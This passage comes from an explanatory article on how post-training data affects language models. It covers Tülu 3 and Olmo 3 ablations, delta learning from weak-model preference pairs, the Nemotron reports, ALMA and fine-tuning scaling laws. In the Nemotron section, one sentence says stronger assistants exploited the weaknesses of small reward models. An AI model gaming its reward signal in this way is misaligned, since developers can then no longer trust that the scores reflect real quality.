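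Every removal lowered the average by at least 1.2 points, while the five runs with different random seeds differed by only 0.3. The team used the best of those five runs as the full model, which raises its score slightly, but not enough to explain the drops. They published no seed results for individual tests. If the twelve tests vary independently, a single test's score should have a standard deviation of about half a point. The largest drop in each row, between 5 and 19 points, is much bigger than that. Differences of a point or so elsewhere in the table could be noise.

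Each kind of data mostly affected its own skill, so a curve for the average score combines several different curves. The table also contains evidence of redundancy in the mathematics data. About 220,000 of the persona examples are mathematics problems, two-thirds of all the mathematics in the mixture. Removing them along with the other persona data did not change the GSM8K score, while removing all the mathematics lowered it by 12 points. The remaining 114,000 mathematics examples were apparently enough for that test. On MATH, which uses competition problems, removing the persona data lowered the score by 1.4 points and removing all the mathematics lowered it by 8.

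The drop in IFEval presumably comes from the persona set's 30,000 precise instructions, which make up only 3% of the mixture. The team had written these to cover the same 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, such as a required number of paragraphs. To check whether the skill carried over, they built a second test with 52 other constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The full model met 17.6% of these, and the model without persona data met 18.0%. The 30,000 examples had taught the model the tested constraints but very little about following unfamiliar ones. The gains from the mathematics data did carry over. On a mathematics test that the team had not used during development, the model scored 32.3 with the data and 23.3 without it.

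### New prompts and repeated prompts

To make preference pairs, Lambert and colleagues had four models, drawn at random from a pool, answer each prompt. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest mean rating as the chosen response and a random lower-rated one as the rejected response. The final sets contained 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. The larger set adds 83,000 WildChat prompts but leaves out 20,000 pairs about precise instructions, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of quantity.

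In experiments that varied the amount of data, scores on several tests rose with the number of distinct prompts, as did the average score on tests the team had held out. Adding pairs without adding prompts did not raise average scores. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, so it can supply 64,000 pairs or 383,000, depending on how many of the possible pairs a developer uses. Models trained on 383,000 pairs did about as well on average as those trained on 64,000, and slightly worse on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and a reading-comprehension test.

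The extra pairs only compare responses that are already in the data. They may also be less informative, since two middling responses differ less than the best response and a random worse one. Similarly, Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learned little from extra passes over the same comparisons.

The team also found that new prompts gave slightly better results than 100,000 prompts from the same sources that the model had already seen in SFT, although the best mixture contained both. Including pairs in which one response came from the Tülu SFT model improved results over using only other models' responses. Like Meta's weekly batches, these pairs reinforce or discourage responses the model already tends to give. They made up only 7% of the 8B model's final set.

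The choice of judge made little difference. When five judges each labelled the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting models averaged between 56.6 and 57.3. Training settings had a much larger effect. The team used a version of DPO that divides each response's log probability by its length, so that long responses don't dominate. The model averaged 55.7 before preference training, and between 46.8 and 57.3 after training on UltraFeedback with this method, depending on the learning rate, the constant β and the number of passes through the data. A badly tuned run can therefore make useful preference data look harmful, and any curve of score against amount of data depends on how well the researchers tuned each point.

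### Gains by stage in the largest model

Tülu 3's final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It used 29,946 prompts for the smaller models: the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, plus instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the 405B model the team kept only the 7,500 MATH problems, since GSM8K scores were already very high and the instruction prompts had not helped much in early runs. The 405B model's scores after each stage were:

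| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO added 2.1 points to the average, but almost 90% of that came from the model-judged AlpacaEval. The other nine scores rose by about a quarter of a point on average. Preference training did more for the 8B model, which gained 10.5 points on MATH, 8.1 on GSM8K and 21.1 on AlpacaEval.

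The last stage added 1.1 points to the average, mostly through gains on MATH. The first 25 training steps raised the MATH score by over 5 points, and it was still rising when the team ran out of computing time and stopped after 75 steps. The same stage raised the 8B model's average by 0.4 points and left the 70B model's unchanged. These two smaller models also made modest gains on individual tests, the largest of which was 3.3 points on GSM8K for the 8B model.

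### Good pairs from weak models

Tülu 3's pipeline relies on strong models to write the chosen responses and on GPT-4o to rate them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is necessary. They kept the 8B SFT model and its preference prompts, but had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct every rejected one. They used no judge and counted the larger model's response as the better one.

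The 3B model scored about the same as the model it was supposed to improve, averaging 57.5 on eleven tests against 57.2 for Tülu's 8B SFT model. Yet DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. Most of that difference comes from AlpacaEval, so the result is best treated as a tie. But generating the responses for the new pairs took only about 6% as much computation, and the new pairs didn't need the GPT-4o ratings, which had cost about $10,000.

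Geng and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between the two responses in a pair, which they call the delta. If the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful respect, the model can learn to improve in that respect, even beyond the chosen response. They first showed this with an artificial goal, the number of bold headings in a response. A 3B Llama model used 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated its training data. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average hardly changed. The experiment confirms the mechanism but also shows a risk, because preference training amplifies whatever difference the pairs contain and does not stop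 at a sensible amount.

They proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model that here sorts points into two classes. Each model corresponds to a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. For example, a student that is right 80% of the time would get worse by copying either of two teachers that are right 67% and 60% of the time. But training the student towards the first teacher's labels and away from the second's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. That difference points partly towards the true direction, because the first teacher is closer to it. The teachers' mistakes also affect the student, but in a space with many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes and so don't reinforce them.

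The useful part of the push is proportional to

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²),

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines of the angles between the true direction and those of the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. In this example the cosines are about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072. For a student that is already right 90% of the time, the cosine is 0.95 and the same two teachers give only 0.02. The better the student, the less it gains from the same contrast. Training also has to stop before the student starts to absorb the teachers' errors.

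Geng and colleagues tested how large the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses needs to be by pairing seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own data and the cheap pairs both have larger gaps than that, which helps explain the tie.

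The quality of the chosen responses still matters up to a point. Pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B models raised the average by only 2.1 points, probably because the 1.5B model is much weaker than Tülu's model. Once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model in training, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and its gains kept growing with that model's strength. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model did better than SFT on responses from the 72B model. But Tülu's SFT model had already learned from strong demonstrations, which probably left less for further SFT to add.

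Two combinations made the trained model worse: 72B responses paired with 32B responses, and 72B responses paired with 14B responses. In both, the two responses differed little and were far better than the trained model's own. DPO made both responses less likely during training, so the model may have unlearned good answers. Every combination used the same number of pairs, so preference data of a fixed size can help or harm depending on which models wrote the responses.

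### How the recipe changed for Olmo 3

OLMo is the Allen Institute's family of fully open models, with public pretraining data as well. OLMo 2 used nearly the same method as Tülu 3 for its preference data, which raised the 7B SFT model's average from 50.0 to 54.8. Geng and colleagues reached 55.0 with their 3B and 1.5B responses. The next generation adopted their idea. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe two kinds of assistant: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The amounts of data changed as follows:

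| Model | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

The number of demonstrations more than doubled and the number of reinforcement learning prompts grew three- to sixfold, while the number of preference pairs stayed about the same or fell. Many of the demonstrations share a prompt. For example, 753,000 of Think's come from about 47,000 OpenThoughts mathematics questions with 16 solutions each. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so its count leaves out the demonstrations already used to train Think. Including those, it was trained on over four million. Starting from Think raised Instruct's average from 44.5 to 47.8 without making its answers noticeably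 longer. The base models were also trained on some instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining.

To choose the mixture, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 demonstrations and added up to 100,000 more of one kind. The additions raised the reasoning model's average score by 1.7 points (safety data) to 8.1 points (a set of checked reasoning problems). The direct model's average fell by 2.0 points with safety data and rose by as much as 1.9 points with WildChat, so roughly doubling a dataset can raise or lower the same average, depending on what the developer adds. These averages do not include a safety test, so they leave out the main benefit of safety data.

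### How much contrast and how many pairs

Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses in Think's preference pairs, and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones, both with reasoning. Further SFT with the chosen responses as demonstrations lowered a 7B model's average from 70.3 to 64.5. Applying DPO to the pairs instead raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

This result agrees with Geng and colleagues about preference pairs but not about SFT. They found that responses from a stronger model made good demonstrations. Here, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, 13 points above the Olmo model, but fine-tuning on its responses made the Olmo model worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these responses were weaker than the demonstrations the Olmo model had already learned from. If so, a strong model's benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether its responses will improve a model that has already learned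 from other demonstrations.

The team compared several sources of preference pairs for the 7B Instruct model:

| Preference data | Average of 9 tests |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Same method with a newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| … and always including responses from weak models | 56.3 |
| … and always rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
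| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs combined | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge brought no improvement at first. The team thinks this was because all the models in the pool had become good, so the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. Making the rejected responses worse added two points. Combining two kinds of preference signal (last row) gave a further large gain, about 70% of which comes from one test, BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On the other eight tests, the combination scored about one point higher on average than the Qwen3 pairs alone.

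Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose with the number of these pairs until about 75,000 to 100,000, then stopped improving or fell. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. No single dataset size was best for every skill, so the team treated size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

Tülu 3's scores, by contrast, had kept rising with more distinct prompts. The content of the pairs may explain the difference. When one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, the two responses also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, such as length. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. As with the bold headings, more training pushes the model further towards longer responses. DPO made one pass over the data, so a larger set also meant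 longer training, and the peak may reflect too much optimisation more than too many examples. However, GPT-judged pairs had a similar length bias, and early experiments with them showed similar trends.

The team limited the length difference between the two responses in each chat and multi-turn preference pair to 100 tokens. This lowered the Instruct model's mathematics scores after DPO but gave a better 7B model after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a model with shorter answers makes better use of a fixed length limit during reinforcement learning.

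### What verifiable rewards now do

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was a short final stage in Tülu 3, but it accounts for some of the largest gains in Olmo 3. The next table shows the 32B models' scores after each stage. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and IFBench tests whether models follow precise instructions, using constraints that differ from IFEval's. The two reinforcement learning columns for Think show the same run after 750 and 2,300 steps.

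| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

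Scores on IFBench rose, whereas Tülu 3's persona demonstrations had improved performance only on the constraints they covered. Part of the reason may be more varied training constraints, since the team also used a training set made to accompany IFBench. The model also practises meeting constraints by trial and error here, instead of copying responses that meet them.

The team extended training from 750 to 2,300 steps by making more passes over the same prompts, and the IFBench score still rose by 20 points. Repeated prompts are more useful here than in Tülu 3's preference data because the model writes new responses each time and the program checks them. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much training this stage provides. This stage's main requirement is computation. For the 32B reasoning model, the team used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them.

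A prompt can still stop being useful, because the training method compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt. If the model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, the two correct responses score 0.75 above average and the other six score 0.25 below, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens less than 1% of the time when the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, but 43% of the time when the chance is 90%. The team therefore removed prompts that the 7B reasoning model solved in more than five of eight attempts and, during training, replaced prompts whose responses all earned the same reward.

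For general chat, rewards came from a Qwen3 model instead of a checking program. The model judged responses, sometimes against a reference answer. Training only on precise instructions had raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Mixing in chat prompts reduced this problem, but the 32B models' AlpacaEval scores still fell during reinforcement learning. By the end, the Think model had lost its entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO.

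Preference pairs remained useful alongside reinforcement learning. On ten tests, the 7B reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. These are single runs, so the difference between DPO alone and reinforcement learning alone may not be reliable. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two stages teach partly different things. After DPO, the model was also more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward.

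In a separate experiment, the team skipped both earlier stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B base model, using 13,300 mathematics problems. Its AIME scores rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Demonstrations are therefore not necessary for improving mathematical reasoning, at least when the base model has already seen reasoning traces in pretraining.

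## Human labels and machine-made examples: the Nemotron reports

Models wrote most of the responses behind Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so the size of those datasets is a poor measure of how much people contributed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives both the size of the dataset and the amount of human annotation. NVIDIA trained this 340-billion-parameter assistant, released in June 2024, using about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were demonstrations, and the other half were HelpSteer2 examples used to train the reward model. Models generated over 98% of the SFT and preference data. The recipe used less than half as many human-annotated prompts as InstructGPT's, but it had about 1.5 million training examples.

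### From topics to preference pairs

NVIDIA's team began by having Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open assistant from Mistral, list broad topics and then narrower ones. Together with some topics the team had collected by hand, these came to 3,000. Mixtral wrote questions about each topic and then made them more specific, because its first attempts were usually very short. For mathematics and coding, the team started from 17,000 mathematical terms and 12,000 Python terms. They made other prompts by adding a checkable requirement, such as a number of paragraphs, to an existing prompt.

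Nvidia also used real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. On average, Mixtral's answers to these prompts got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model than its answers to the synthetic prompts, so the synthetic prompts were probably easier.

A model generated the demonstrations by writing both sides of three-turn conversations. The team gave it a personality to imitate when writing as the user, and cut polite phrases that real users rarely type. The reward model then scored the conversations, and the team discarded those below a threshold.

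To make preference pairs, the team had several intermediate versions of the assistant answer each prompt. If the prompt had a known answer or a program could check the response, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For other prompts, they first used a language model as the judge, then switched to the reward model. On RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model 54%.

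The 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples therefore influenced the selection of a much larger set of data. The figure of 20,000 also leaves out human work that NVIDIA got from elsewhere, including the LMSYS users' prompts and the reference answers to GSM8K and MATH problems. It doesn't count any human data that Mistral used to train Mixtral, either.

### Scores after each stage

The team split SFT into a coding stage and a general stage because training on everything at once made some coding skills interfere with others. They then applied DPO and three rounds of their own method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). The base model scored 57.3 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

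| Stage | Examples | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding SFT | 800,000 | 6.79 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 46.4 |
| General SFT | 200,000 | 7.99 | 78.3 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO | 160,000 | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 300,000 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 300,000 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 300,000 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

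If we count the RPO pairs once, the sets add up to 1.46 million examples, and the 20,000 human-annotated ones make up 1.4% of them. The share is this small partly because the coding set is so large. If all 10,000 human demonstrations went into general SFT, they made up 5% of that stage.

DPO changed the scores very little, while the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. DPO uses only the order of the two responses. RPO also uses the difference between their reward-model scores, and trains the assistant until

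β·log(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − β·log(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)) ≈ r_chosen − r_rejected.

If the reward model scores two responses almost equally, RPO hardly pushes them apart. The team had found that DPO kept widening the gap in likelihood between the two responses and made good responses less likely just because they had ranked second. Llama 2 also used information about how much better one response was than the other, as a margin in training its reward model.

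However, RPO also had almost twice as many pairs as DPO, with looser filtering, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from the method. The added requirements in the prompts came from IFEval's own templates, so some of the IFEval gain may not extend to other kinds of instruction, as with Tülu 3's persona data. The later RPO rounds added little except on HumanEval, where the changes between rounds amount to only four to eight of its 164 problems.

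Every new stage in the table changed the kind of data or the starting model, so the table doesn't measure returns to the amount of data. The team says that coding needed a substantial number of examples, but it reports scores only for the full 800,000.

### Larger SFT sets, then smaller ones

NVIDIA's SFT sets first grew and then shrank, according to its reports *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026):

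| Model | Date | Parameters | SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 | June 2024 | 340 billion | 1 million examples |
| Llama-Nemotron | May 2025 | 8 to 253 billion | 33 million examples |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 32 billion | over 18 million examples |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 121 billion | over 7 million examples |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | 224,000 packed sequences |

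Ultra's figure counts packed sequences, each of which joins many conversations into one long text, so it isn't comparable with the others. Ultra's sequences held at most about 70 billion tokens in total. Nano's training run used 832,000 sequences with room for roughly 215 billion tokens, including repeated passes. Ultra, the largest model in the Nemotron 3 series, may therefore have gone through much less SFT than Nano, the smallest.

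Llama-Nemotron's 33 million examples have little variety for such a large dataset. Mathematics and coding make up 97% of them, while chat, instruction following and safety together make up 0.4%. Almost 20 million are short mathematics solutions. To produce these, NVIDIA had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 64 times and kept the attempts that reached the expected answer. The total also excludes Meta's earlier post-training of the assistants that the two larger Llama-Nemotron models started from.

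NVIDIA did test quantity in this report, increasing the number of coding demonstrations from 25,000 to 736,000, and performance improved without plateauing. But the mix of problems also changed. The largest gains came when the team generated more solutions to hard competition problems, before it extended the set to all of its questions. NVIDIA had only 28,904 distinct questions, so 736,000 demonstrations would mean about 25 solutions per question. The result agrees with *OpenThoughts*, where coding accuracy also kept rising with additional solutions to the same questions.

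Other increases in the later reports are harder to interpret. Between Nano and Super, the number of customer service conversations involving tool use rose from 15,588 to 279,116, and the number of subject areas rose from 5 to 838. The average score on TauBench, which tests such conversations, rose from 49.0 to 61.2. But Super is also almost four times as large as Nano, and its training used different teacher models and more reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could explain the gain.

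For Nano, NVIDIA set the size of each dataset by estimating how much a model needed for its best performance on that task alone. The team must therefore have seen some gains level off, but the report gives only the resulting mixture. Reinforcement learning after about three passes over the SFT data matched or beat continuing SFT to about five passes in every area tested. The best number of passes seems to vary between recipes, since *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the best results after about 1.5.

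NVIDIA kept using human preference data as its synthetic sets grew. Nano's reward model was trained on HelpSteer3 and part of a collection of 140,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, and Super's also used newly collected human preferences. For Ultra, NVIDIA trained a larger reward model on more data, because stronger assistants were better at exploiting the weaknesses of small reward models.

### Two explanations for the small human count

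Nemotron-4 might have needed few human labels because its base model already had most of the necessary abilities. It might also have received a lot of supervision indirectly, through models whose developers had already paid for it.

An intermediate Nemotron model trained on data from Mixtral surpassed Mixtral, which gives some support to the idea that the model's ability came mostly from its base model. NVIDIA then used the intermediate model to generate the next round of data, and concluded that a teacher does not limit how good its student can become. A year later, *Llama-Nemotron* took almost the opposite view of SFT. Its largest model could approach its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, through SFT but needed reinforcement learning to surpass it on graduate-level science questions.

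The two findings are compatible. Besides imitating Mixtral, the Nemotron-4 team filtered the responses and trained on preferences, and both steps add information about which responses are better. Their base model was also stronger than Mixtral's. Geng and colleagues likewise found that preference pairs from weak models can improve a stronger one.

Nemotron may still have needed Mixtral as a teacher, even though it outperformed it. Mixtral had already learned what an assistant's answer looks like, and Nemotron could learn that from it while drawing on its own better knowledge. Testing whether the teacher was necessary requires a pipeline with no previously trained assistant.

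### ALMA and its 9,000 labels

*ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) came close to such a pipeline. The Meta team started with the base model Llama 3 8B, 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 responses that people had rated from 0 to 10. All further training data came from versions of the same model.

The team gave the base model three to five seed prompts at a time and had it write another, until they had 100 million distinct prompts. They grouped similar prompts into a million clusters. Each round used one new prompt from each of 50,000 clusters, so that common requests such as travel plans would not dominate. Up to three versions of the model produced 200 responses per prompt, and a judge picked the best. The team then retrained the base model on the seed demonstrations and all the responses chosen so far.

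The judge was the same base model, fine-tuned on the 4,000 ratings. With 200 responses to compare, whole-number scores produced many ties, so the team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 9 and 40% to 8 produces 8.6. Averaging raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 67% to 85%.

The table shows average scores out of 10 on five sets of chat prompts, from GPT-4o and from Armo, an open reward model:

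| Model | GPT-4o | Armo |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with three examples in the prompt | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| After SFT on 5,000 demonstrations | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| After ten more rounds | 8.22 | 8.34 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 |

By GPT-4o's scores, the 5,000 demonstrations closed 93% of the gap between the base model and Meta's assistant, and the 500,000 machine-made examples closed most of the rest. GPT-4o's scores are a fairer measure here than Armo's, because the team used Armo's to develop the method.

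ALMA also provides a rough curve for machine-made data. The first 250,000 examples raised the Armo score by 0.42 points, and the next 250,000 raised it by 0.14. The slowdown is probably not due to worse data, since the later examples came partly from improved models and should have been slightly better. The method replaced human work with computation. Ten rounds required 100 million responses, and the whole process took about five days on 512 NVIDIA H100 processors.

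ALMA is good evidence that a base model can produce most of the data for a capable chatbot, but ALMA may also have relied on answers written by other models. Its 5,000 demonstrations came from Daring-Anteater, a dataset from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project. NVIDIA was generating nearly all of its SFT data with models at the time, so many of the demonstrations were probably machine-written. If so, ALMA used only a few thousand answers from other models, but those answers produced most of the improvement.

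Yasunaga and colleagues did not vary the number of seed examples or study safety. They claim to match Meta's assistant only on typical chat tests, which barely measure mathematics or coding ability.

### When the student cannot produce the answer

Llama 3's 405B model gained nothing from its own unchecked code, which suggests that self-generated examples are less useful on harder tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* offers newer evidence. After SFT and reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers and used them to improve the general model, the student. The student writes a response, and the reward for each token is log p_teacher − log p_student, the difference between the log probabilities that the two models give it. The student therefore learns which of its own choices the teacher would favor, instead of copying the teacher's text. Some of the results were:

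| Test | SFT | Reinforcement learning | After learning from teachers | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (TauBench Telecom) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student closed 90% of the gap to its teacher in customer service but only 17% on the expert questions. The reasoning teacher had trained on another 40 billion tokens, including many solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger outside model. NVIDIA suggests that the student rarely produced the kind of reasoning its teacher had learned from these solutions, so the teacher's feedback was of little use.

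Adding a brief round of SFT on the teachers' own training data before this stage raised the final web research score from 33.0 to 44.4, but the expert-question score rose only from 26.3 to 26.7, which could be noise. So a little data can prepare a model to use feedback on tasks it can nearly do, while harder reasoning may need many more demonstrations from a stronger model, or reinforcement learning.

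Even a base model's abilities may come partly from another model's demonstrations. Nemotron 3 Nano's pretraining data contained 4.3 million scientific questions with reasoning and answers by Qwen3-235B, about 32 billion tokens in all. Developers could fine-tune such a base model on very few demonstrations and still be relying on the millions in its pretraining data. A clean test of how much human input an assistant needs would have to start from a base model whose pretraining data contained no answers written by AI assistants.

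## How base-model size changes the returns

A larger base model usually knows more before post-training begins. It may therefore need fewer examples to reach a given score, and it may also gain more, or less, from each further example. These effects are separate, as some invented accuracies for a small model and two large ones show:

| Training examples | Small model | Large model A | Large model B |
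|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 70% | 50% |

The two large models, A and B, both score 40% after 100 examples, while the small model needs 10,000 to reach the same score. Each further tenfold increase in data adds 15 points for Model A, 10 for the small model and only 5 for Model B.

The choice of unit also matters, as it did for the Llama 3 mathematics curves of Raghavendra and colleagues. Over the whole table, model A gains more points than the small model (30 versus 20) but improves less relative to its starting score (75% versus 100%).

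### A joint law for model size and data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for one formula that covers both model size and fine-tuning data. The Google team pretrained its own models, with 1 to 16 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on English–German translation, English–Chinese translation, and summarisation in four languages. When they updated all of a model's parameters, the training sets ranged from 100,000 examples to 25 million. They fitted the test loss with

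L = A / (N^α · D^β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of fine-tuning examples, and E the loss that would remain however large both became. For English–German translation, the fitted values were A = 120,000, α = 0.52, β = 0.15 and E = 0.75. They give these predictions:

| Parameters | Loss with 100,000 examples | Loss with 1 million examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
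| 2 billion | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The 1.07, for example, comes from dividing 120,000 by 1 billion^0.52 (about 47,900) and by 1 million^0.15 (about 7.9), which gives 0.32, and then adding 0.75. The published exponents have only two digits, and rounding alone could shift the 0.32 by about a fifth, so comparisons between cells are more reliable than the individual values.

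The 2-billion-parameter model reaches about the same loss with 100,000 examples as the 1-billion-parameter model does with a million. On this task, doubling the model's size reduces loss as much as multiplying the data by 2^(α/β), or about 11. The same calculation gives a factor of about 5 for English–Chinese translation and 7 for summarisation. But larger models gain less from further data, because ten times as many examples remove 29% of the loss above E at every size, and a larger model has less of that loss left to remove.

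The last result depends on the formula multiplying the model-size and data terms. If it added them instead, ten times the data would lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. The team tested both versions on results held out from the fit. With full fine-tuning, multiplying gave smaller errors on all three tasks, though only slightly so on summarisation (0.0066 against 0.0072). They had fitted the effect of model size on just four sizes, keeping the 16-billion-parameter model for the test.

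A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean better output. In most of the team's experiments, loss correlated strongly with an automatic score for translation or summary quality, at about −0.98 when they varied model size on English–Chinese translation. But the correlation was only −0.18 for the case in the table above, full fine-tuning on English–German with models of different sizes.

Making the base model larger helped more than pretraining it on more text. On English–German, doubling the number of parameters removes 30% of the loss above E, and doubling the pretraining text removes 14%. On the other two tasks, too, the exponent for model size was about twice the exponent for pretraining data. Either doubling roughly doubles pretraining compute, so the comparison is reasonable, but its range is narrow. The team varied pretraining data only at 1 billion parameters, from 84 to 283 billion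 tokens, and used unfinished versions of the same model for the smaller amounts. The team also warns that creative writing might benefit more than translation from large and varied pretraining data.

The constant A in the formula covers everything about a dataset except its size. Wu and colleagues drew 36 training sets of 20,000 examples each and found that differences in coverage and depth explained over 70% of the variation in loss.

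### Updating all parameters or only a few

Developers can also fine-tune a model without changing its original parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers, and prompt tuning adds trainable vectors in front of the input. Zhang and colleagues found that both methods improve less with additional data than full fine-tuning does. On English–German, using ten times as many examples removes 29% of the loss above E with full fine-tuning, 17% with LoRA and 11% with prompt tuning.

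The best method therefore changes as the dataset grows. The team recommends LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions. The crossover point varied so much between tasks that its value on one task could not be used to predict its value on another. Giving LoRA and prompt tuning more trainable parameters hardly helped, even when the LoRA matrices were 32 times as large.

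However, full fine-tuning usually made the models worse at learning from examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data often made them worse still. LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of that ability. A curve of performance on only the fine-tuning task would not show this decline, which matters more for an assistant than for a translation system.

### A few hundred examples or billions of parameters

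In an earlier study, *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) found that much less extra data could make up for a smaller model. They fine-tuned four sizes of T5, an older Google language model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples of each of twelve tasks. On most tasks, an 800-million-parameter model with four times the data roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter model. Under Zhang and colleagues' English–German fit, making up for a fourfold difference in size would take over a hundred times the data.

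Kirstain and colleagues also compared their 800-million-parameter model with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and saw at most 64 examples in its prompt:

| Test | T5, 32 examples | T5, 512 examples | T5, 2,048 examples | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 65.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
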